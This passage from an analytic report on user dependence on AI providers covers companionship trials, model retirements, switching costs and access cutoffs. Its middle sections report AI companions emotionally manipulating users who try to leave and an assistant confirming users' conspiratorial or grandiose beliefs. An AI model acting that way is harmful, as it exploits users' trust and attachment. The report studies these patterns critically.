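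People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month might lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

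Strong dependence was unusual in this trial. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, only slightly more than the researchers had asked for, although one participant averaged almost 28 minutes.

Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's manner, which is closer to what providers control. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found the pattern in its internal calculations that distinguishes warm replies that invite friendship from cool, formal ones. They then added or subtracted that pattern in measured amounts to make five versions, ranging from cold to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

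People who had a warm version of the AI felt sadder when conversations ended than those who had a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt better understood, by about 10 points, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth because the warmest version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that peak.

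At first, people found warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the same weeks, people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot. After a month, those with warm versions were no healthier emotionally or socially than those with cold ones.

The researchers looked at each person separately and found that 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign that dependence is forming. This figure includes people who had the cold versions, and it describes the direction of two trends rather than any harm. The difference between the groups is a better measure of the effect of warmth. Warm versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

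The two trials had conflicting results on personal conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among people free to talk about anything. Both results may be right, because the trials used different comparison groups and different questions to measure dependence.

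In the British trial, half the participants had a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. They noticed that it remembered them, but this made little difference to how attached they became. This matters for provider power because users who switched to a competitor would lose a bond that depended on memory, whereas a competitor could much more easily copy a warm manner. The trial lasted only four weeks, though, and someone who has spent a year building up a named companion may feel differently about losing its memory.

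### Apps that argue with a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extras, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app.

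Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to a goodbye used emotional pressure. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others said that they would suffer, ignored the goodbye, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The rate was 59 per cent at PolyBuzz, 57 at Talkie, 31 at Replika, 26.5 at Character.ai and 13.5 at Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, used no such pressure in 200 attempts, so a company can build a companion that lets people leave without it. It is unclear from the audit whether the other five companies wanted these replies or whether their models had learned to produce them from romantic fiction and role play.

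The researchers tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 further messages. Those told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds, out of curiosity, and sent 3.6. Pushier replies also prolonged the conversation, but by less, and partly because they made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effect.

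This is weak evidence of lasting dependence, because participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes and the most effective tactic extended their use by less than a minute and a half. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. A company that uses these tactics may therefore get longer sessions but lose subscribers.

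### What happened when companies changed the companion

A better test of whether people depend on one company's product is to take the product away and see whether they go elsewhere. Companies have done this several times.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role play from the app, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Companions that users had thought of as partners now rejected them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarises a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues in which users grieved as if the companion had died and felt betrayed by the company. In March, Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before February.

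Later that year another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Jaime Banks studied its users and found that their response depended on what they thought the companion was. Some saw it as a personality that could exist outside the app and tried to recreate it on another service, while others saw it as part of the app and mourned it. Only the second kind of attachment gives a provider much power, because these users believe no other company could replace the companion.

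The largest case involved GPT-4o, a general assistant that had been ChatGPT's default model for almost fifteen months. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Few users talked about moving to another company's model. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship", meaning that users identify the companion with technology that one company owns. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are presumably more upset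 than most users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest over GPT-4o's replacement as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement of the new model's abilities. This interpretation leaves out people who had built their working methods around how GPT-4o behaved, including one who called it a partner in a creative business. Many users also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about rights or consent.

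Users who got GPT-4o back could not rely on keeping it. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch to a different model when a conversation turned emotional, whichever model the user had picked. Then OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The share was higher among people who could choose the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers, which is still a small minority.

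The second protest was bigger, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT anyway. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also withdrew the version that ChatGPT's users had known best, though developers could still reach an older version through the API.

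Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. This is the best evidence so far of emotional dependence on one provider's product, but it has a serious weakness. Anyone who tried a rival's chatbot and liked it had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o, so the sample tends to miss people who switched. Another weakness is that a language model sorted the posts into themes, and more than a fifth fitted none of them.

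By Emerson's rule, OpenAI had a great deal of power over these users, because they wanted GPT-4o intensely and could get it nowhere else. It could probably have charged them more. Instead it ended the service, which suggests that such a small group's devotion was worth less to the company than the trouble of keeping an old model running. A company with fewer customers, each paying more, might have decided differently. OpenAI had also come to treat emotional reliance as a safety problem, and in October 2025 it added the subject to its standard tests for new models and said it had cut the rate of unsuitable responses by about 80 per cent. This was prudent as well as kind, since bereaved families were suing AI companies by then.

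The model's return in August shows that attached users can sometimes make a provider reverse a decision. A later section considers whether anyone could use such attachment for political ends.

### Letting the assistant decide

People who feel no affection for a chatbot may still let it run parts of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

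The researchers looked for three things that could leave users less able to run their own lives: the assistant encouraging false beliefs, the user handing over moral judgements to it, and the user handing over personal decisions or actions. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each of the three as none, mild, moderate or severe in the remaining conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

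Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, encouragement of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent), and the other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. In the severe cases involving false beliefs, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. In another group of conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, and it supplied the words, the emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later told Claude they regretted it.

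The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An overall average therefore understates the risk for people who bring their personal problems to an assistant.

These ratings measure risk, and the researchers found much less evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent a user seemed to have acted against their own values. The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human judge's, but that is a lenient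 standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" that should have been "severe" as a success.

The researchers also looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe risk got more approval than average and became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the rise may reflect a change in who was sending in ratings. If users do prefer an assistant that takes over, a company that trains its models on users' approval will tend to produce one, even if nobody at the company wants that.

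These conversations don't show whether users would have taken the same advice from another assistant, though in most cases they probably would have. Anyone can put the same question to two chatbots, many of which are free, and switching is easy when an assistant has no personal details about the user. Switching is harder when it has a year's worth of details about someone's marriage or illness that they would have to explain again.

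Advice is also an exception to the rule that a provider gains power only from users who would find it hard to leave. If a provider slants its answers and a user doesn't notice, the user has no reason to look elsewhere, however easy it would be. Trust matters more here than how hard it is to switch. The Collective Intelligence Project pooled three rounds of its survey and found that half of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their interest, although they rated AI companies as less trustworthy than other large corporations. This is strange, since the company decides how the chatbot behaves. A later section covers experiments on how far a provider could exploit such trust.

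### Skills that fade or never form

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some hospitals use AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

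The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so a fall of 6 percentage points in such a short time is striking, but also a reason for caution. The researchers didn't randomise doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a measure of how quickly expertise decays.

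Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library and gave a random half an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI scored 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, so the loss seems to depend on how people use it. The trial was small, though, and a test after about an hour is a poor guide to what people would know after a year on the job.

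METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found evidence by accident that skilled workers rely on AI. In early 2025 it had 16 experienced developers do a randomly chosen set of their tasks with AI and the rest without. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it struggled to recruit developers. It reported in February 2026 that a growing number had declined because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

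The refusals made METR's new results hard to interpret, because the tasks programmers held back may have been those where AI helped most. The refusals are good evidence that programmers badly want these tools, but not that they have forgotten how to program. The first experiment suggests that people can also become reliant on a tool before it saves them any time.

None of these three studies concerns reliance on a particular company. A hospital could buy its detection system from another manufacturer, and a programmer who won't work without AI can choose among several coding assistants. Losing skills takes away the option of doing without AI altogether. Take the firm from the earlier example, which gets 100 a month from its provider and would get 85 by moving to a close rival. Suppose it would once have got 70 by having staff do the work themselves, but after two years out of practice would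 get only 40. The provider can still worsen its terms by no more than 15, because beyond that the firm would move to the rival. But if the rival closes or shuts the firm out, the provider can worsen its terms by up to 60, rather than the 30 that would have been possible if the staff had kept their skills.

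## How hard is it to leave an AI provider?

In the invented example, moving cost the firm either 5 or 20 a month, and at 20 the provider could impose much worse terms without losing the firm. Real users aren't billed for moving, so the cost is hard to observe. We can get some idea of it from what users would have to rebuild with a new provider, and from how many of them move anyway or use two providers at once.

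### What a person would have to rebuild

An assistant's stored memory grows with every month of use, so a rival has more to catch up on. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says the main difficulty in changing assistants is moving this saved context, since users have little else to learn.

Providers now offer tools that make it easier to switch to them from a rival. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* gives users a request to paste into their old assistant, which then writes out what it knows about them. They paste the answer into Claude's memory settings, and Anthropic advertises that the process takes under a minute. Google added a similar tool to its assistant, Gemini, in March 2026. Users can also upload an archive of their old conversations to Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). At launch, Google excluded business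 accounts and people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

A provider has much more reason to help people join than to help them leave. MemoryPlugin's *Switch from Claude to ChatGPT without starting from scratch* says that Claude's users can download their conversations but that ChatGPT has no built-in way to import them. MemoryPlugin sells a product for this problem, so it has an interest in describing the gap. Users can also ask the old provider's model to write a summary, then paste it into the new provider's model. This works without the old provider's cooperation, at least for now, but that provider could train its model to refuse or to leave things out.

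A summary also loses detail. It might include the fact that the user's sister has diabetes but leave out months of conversation about what she can eat. Habits don't transfer at all, and a familiar manner transfers only as well as the new model can imitate it. For the people who protested over GPT-4o, the imitation wasn't close enough.

### What a firm would have to rebuild

A firm usually has more to move, and much of it relates to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

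| What the firm has built up | Why it grows with use | What happens to it in a move |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions its software sends to the model | Staff add to them whenever the model makes a mistake | The text moves, but staff must test and adjust it for the new model |
| A fine-tuned model, which has had extra training on the firm's own examples | The firm gathers more examples and repeats the training | The firm can take its examples, but usually not a model that the provider keeps private |
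| Agent tools | Each new task needs another connection and more permissions | Some connections move, but the firm must issue passwords and permissions again |
| Security and legal approvals | Each new use of sensitive data needs a review | Reviewers must examine the new provider |
| Staff training | More staff learn the product and its quirks | General skill moves, but knowledge of the quirks doesn't |
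| Cloud contracts that include AI | The firm promises to spend more in return for discounts | The promise still binds the firm, though the same cloud may sell a rival's model |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists several of these as switching costs, along with the private tests firms use to check a model's answers. Those tests can also make leaving easier, because a firm with good ones can quickly find out whether another provider's model is good enough for its needs.

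Switching costs don't always keep a firm with its provider. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. A hospital or bank would find this much harder because, as Taboga notes, it needs a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal liability. A hospital may also need approval before it can send patient records to a rival provider, however good the rival's model is.

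### Do consumers use more than one assistant?

Two recent sources seem to contradict each other on how many AI assistants people use. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 per cent of 170 active users said they used at least two. But *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, found that 86 per cent of American users used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026.

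The survey reached unusually tech-savvy people and relied on self-reports. Apptopia counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month, and didn't count use through a website. Apptopia's figure is the better guide to ordinary consumers, although it misses someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Gemini on a laptop.

People who use only one AI assistant aren't necessarily locked in to it. Apptopia's explanation is that the products are so similar that most people don't need a second. It found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the other three pairings it checked, people kept using the new app but spent even more time in the old one. This might be loyalty, but people who download a second assistant may also be getting more interested in AI generally.

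Many subscribers leave within a year. According to the venture capital firm a16z, 68 per cent of people who paid for ChatGPT were still paying a year later, as were 57 per cent of those who paid for Gemini. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app did far worse, even though Microsoft makes the software that runs most office computers. Apptopia estimates that the app's daily American users fell by 84 per cent between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000, before Microsoft merged it into another app.

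Apptopia reported in its May brief that almost none of the heaviest users of AI apps stopped using them from one month to the next, whereas half of casual users did. But this counts only people who gave up AI apps altogether, so it doesn't include heavy users who switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

### How often do developers and firms move?

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, so they can often change models by editing a line of code. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin found that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used several models. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it seemed to replace mainly older versions of Claude, while some other companies' releases added use without clearly reducing the use of existing models.

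*State of AI* (2026) examined OpenRouter traffic totalling 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words by which providers measure and price use. It found that users whose needs matched a model well early on tended to stay with it, and called this the "glass slipper" effect. Users who stay because a model suits their needs aren't locked in.

Over a longer period, the leading American companies' share of OpenRouter traffic fell sharply. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which outsiders can use only on the companies' terms, handled 62 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23 per cent that July. These companies' own traffic had still grown almost forty-fold since January 2025, but total traffic grew even faster. Their share therefore fell mostly because new work went elsewhere.

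OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch, so its figures show what customers do when switching is easy. In mid-2025, closed models still handled about 80 per cent of tokens there, at an average price of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open models. Quality and reliability seem likelier explanations than Taboga's view that customers paid more partly to avoid the effort of migrating, because migrating is unusually easy on OpenRouter.

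For firms in general, the best evidence is payment data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4 per cent of their business customers a month. At that rate, each would lose nearly 40 per cent of its existing customers in a year. By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers, with 34.4 per cent of firms paying Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paying OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* described the software industry as the most dynamic yet seen, with newcomers able to upset market leaders within months.

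Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In January, 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of firms paying either company paid both. Combined with the April figures, this implies that roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers still paid OpenAI, so some firms may have begun to settle on one provider.

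The Decoder points out that Ramp's index covers mostly American firms and counts which providers they pay, but not how much they use each one. A firm that uses Claude and has a few forgotten ChatGPT subscriptions counts as a customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp also suggests that different teams prefer different products. A firm whose engineers rely on Claude and whose sales staff rely on ChatGPT has two providers, but its engineers would still have to rebuild their work if they lost Claude. By Emerson's rule, a second provider makes the firm less dependent only if that provider could take over the first one's work.

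### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic lost its own in a dispute over military uses of AI. This gave many people a reason to leave ChatGPT that was unrelated to its quality. Campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios) reported that an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers.

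Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from Sensor Tower, another app-tracking company. American uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295 per cent higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday, when it reached the top of Apple's American app store. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

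A rise of 295 per cent means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, but Lee didn't say how many people that was. Over the four days from 28 February, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level. That would mean an extra 400,000 deletions if Americans normally delete ChatGPT 50,000 times a day, or an extra 4 million if they normally delete it 500,000 times a day. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*, OpenAI had just claimed more than 900 million weekly users worldwide. Even 4 million would be less than half of one per cent of them, though a much larger share of American users.

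Deleting an app is also a poor measure of leaving. People can delete the app and keep using ChatGPT in a browser, or stop using ChatGPT and leave the app on their phone.

Daily use is better evidence. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but Lee put the drop from the previous week at only 2 per cent. Visits to the website were down 17 per cent. The dates suggest that she compared a Sunday with a Monday, which makes both weekly figures less reliable. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose by 3 per cent on the Monday.

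The tracking companies disagreed on whether downloads of ChatGPT fell. Sensor Tower reported that American downloads fell by 5 per cent on 1 March. Similarweb, quoted in Digiday's *In graphic detail*, estimated a rise of almost 4 per cent to 312,210, compared with 185,510 for Claude.

ChatGPT had been losing market share for months before the boycott. According to Apptopia, its share of daily American users of the leading chatbot apps fell from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February, then to 38.7 per cent in March, about the same drop as in the month before. The monthly figures are too coarse to show whether the boycott sped up the decline.

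Claude's rise was much more abrupt. Its daily American users grew by 167 per cent in March, and its share rose from about 4 per cent in February to 16.6 per cent in July, before slipping to 14.4 per cent in August. The boycott was only one cause. Claude had been climbing since late January, and Apptopia attributed most of the rise to a better product and to advertising. Anthropic had run Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

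Neither Sensor Tower's report nor Apptopia's briefs show whether people who deleted ChatGPT came back. The nearest figure is Apptopia's estimate that about a quarter of people who have stopped using AI apps return in any given month, but it leaves out people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude, since they never stopped using AI. Claude's share in August was still more than three times its share in February, so many of its new users probably stayed. ChatGPT also kept growing worldwide, and its app passed one billion monthly users in May, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

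The boycott is good evidence that ordinary users can leave quickly when they want to. Claude's import tool, which was new at the time, must have made this easier, though nobody has published how many people used it. The boycott is much weaker evidence about everyone who stayed. Some may have found moving too much trouble, which would be lock-in, but others hadn't heard about the deal, didn't mind it or approved of it. A survey of people who wanted to leave and didn't would help tell these groups apart.

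### How far does competition protect users?

How far a provider can worsen its terms before customers leave depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives and how hard it is to switch. Competition has done the most to narrow the quality gap, and open-weight models are an important part of that competition. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the third-best model is nearly as good as the best and anyone may run it, the leading providers can't worsen their terms much on the strength of quality alone.

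But a published model still needs computers to run it, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days because it didn't have enough to meet demand. Other companies can also run an open-weight model, and a firm with its own engineers and machines can run one without a provider. Taboga expects only a minority of customers to have the means to do this. Most would still need to buy the service, though they would have more sellers to choose from.

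The average price American firms paid per million tokens also fell by 41 per cent between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents, according to an estimate by Ramp reported in Fortune (2026). Part of this fall probably came from firms choosing cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September.

If every AI provider cuts its prices by the same amount, customers save money but find it no easier to leave. A provider's hold on its customers weakens when a rival's prices fall further than its own, as Lindy's move suggests. Prices also matter when customers can cut back. Fortune reported that the top 1 per cent of spenders bring in about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from firms, and that this group cut its spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. Each provider depends heavily on these customers,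 so by Emerson's rule they have considerable power over it, while a dental practice with five subscriptions has almost none.

The leading model also changes often, which gives firms a reason to design software that lets them swap models. Yet new releases don't seem to take many users from rivals. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* that Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model, and ChatGPT's grew when Anthropic released one. In a fast-growing market, however, new users can easily mask departures. It will be easier to tell how well providers keep their users as growth slows, and Apptopia reports that growth in daily users has slowed every month this year.

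### Would agents be harder to leave?

Most of this evidence is about chatbots and programming tools. An agent that manages someone's email, calendar and bills could be harder to replace. Its owner would have to give a new agent access to each account. The old agent may also have learned things that nobody wrote down, such as which supplier answers the phone and which invoices need checking. A one-page summary would miss much of this, and the owner might not know what was missing until something went wrong.

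A company that already holds a person's accounts has a further advantage. With the user's permission, Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos and past searches. This benefits people moving to Gemini, as Sanglaji says, but a rival would need Google's cooperation to offer the same.

Programming agents are the most widely used so far, and they don't seem especially hard to leave. In May 2026 Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks as Anthropic's tool for less money and that switching between them cost very little. Taboga is more cautious, because firms build these tools into the systems that test and release their software. Switching may be easy partly because the code stays in the customer's files, where any agent can read it. Agents for other work could store their notes the same way. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects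 models to other software, already reduce the work of reconnecting agents, and a new agent could do much of the moving itself. Whether leaving stays easy will therefore depend a lot on whether agents keep what they learn in the customer's files or on the provider's computers.

Even if agents are easy to replace, people may be less willing to run two of them than to use two chatbots. Giving two companies access to a bank account doubles the number of places a thief could attack, and two agents working separately might both pay the same bill. Firms could divide the work between agents, but then each agent would have information about only its own part. If most people settle on a single agent, they will have no second provider that already has their information when the first raises its price or closes their account.

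## What does a provider gain by choosing who gets access?

If a shopkeeper decides each morning whom to serve, people have a reason to stay on his good side that they wouldn't have if he sold to anyone who paid the marked price. Political scientists make a similar distinction in public spending. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (2013), by Susan Stokes and colleagues, calls a benefit programmatic if the rules for getting it are public and actually decide who gets it. A pension that everyone receives at 67 is programmatic, but a food parcel that a party worker hands out as he sees fit is not, and people who want one may become his clients.

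When an AI provider decides case by case who gets access to a model, customers have to guess what would count against them. If the provider sold the same model on published terms and kept to them, customers would know what they must do to keep the service and would gain nothing by flattering the provider.

The guess alone can change what the customer does. The firm in the earlier example would lose 50 a month for a year, or 600 in all, by leaving its provider. Suppose it is considering public criticism of the provider and believes this would raise its chance of losing access by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of speaking is 60, so the firm will keep quiet unless speaking is worth more than that. A firm with a similar provider it could switch to would lose only 15 a month, so its expected cost would be 18. The provider may not intend to punish anyone, and may never learn that the firm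 held back.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf and Cursor are programming tools that let developers choose among several companies' models. Some of those companies also sell programming tools, so Windsurf and Cursor buy from their competitors.

In June 2025 Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf complained that it had less than a week's warning and had always been willing to pay (*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025, now on the site of its later owner, Cognition). It could buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough, so it took the models away from free users, cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, and let people connect their own Anthropic accounts.

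Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude just after the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), and said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as anyone outside knew, Windsurf was still independent. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which explains why Anthropic had to ration Claude but not why it chose to cut Windsurf's access.

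OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf. By 16 July 2025, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) described Windsurf and Anthropic as "friends again".

Cursor had more warning. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* to stop supplying models on 12 November and said Cursor would get no new ones in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI said the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided.

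OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission was about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI added that it faced a new level of accountability for how people used its forthcoming model, Astra.

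Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed several ways for Cursor's users to get around the cutoff. They could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account, though this would not work with autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor, or use another company's model. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of user traffic, though he had good reason to play down the loss. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

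On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains Astra. In return, OpenAI said, the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026).

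It is hard to tell which company gave way. OpenAI seems to have got tighter terms, but SpaceX got the model that OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If Truell's figure of 5 per cent is right, Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Emerson's rule would then predict roughly what happened, a bargain in which each side got something.

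### What the two withdrawals could achieve

A provider that refuses to supply a competing tool can draw users from that tool to its own. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that the Cursor decision strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative for people who wanted OpenAI's models.

A provider can also gain some say over who buys its customers. A start-up built on Claude is worth less to OpenAI if Anthropic might withdraw Claude on the day of the sale, or even on the day the press reports it. Dependence on a model then becomes influence over who owns a company, which is the kind of spread Emerson described. Observers had worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would pull their models when SpaceX announced the Cursor deal in June. But SpaceX went ahead at $60 billion, so the risk can't have been decisive for a tool that offers so many models.

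Anthropic's treatment of the two tools is hard to explain by one rule. It would not supply Windsurf, which OpenAI was expected to buy. Yet when SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, bought Cursor, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Anthropic may simply have had more capacity by 2026, or have feared Grok less than ChatGPT. But it was also reportedly paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the use of data centres, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, while Windsurf had no comparable leverage over it.

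### Starlink in Ukraine

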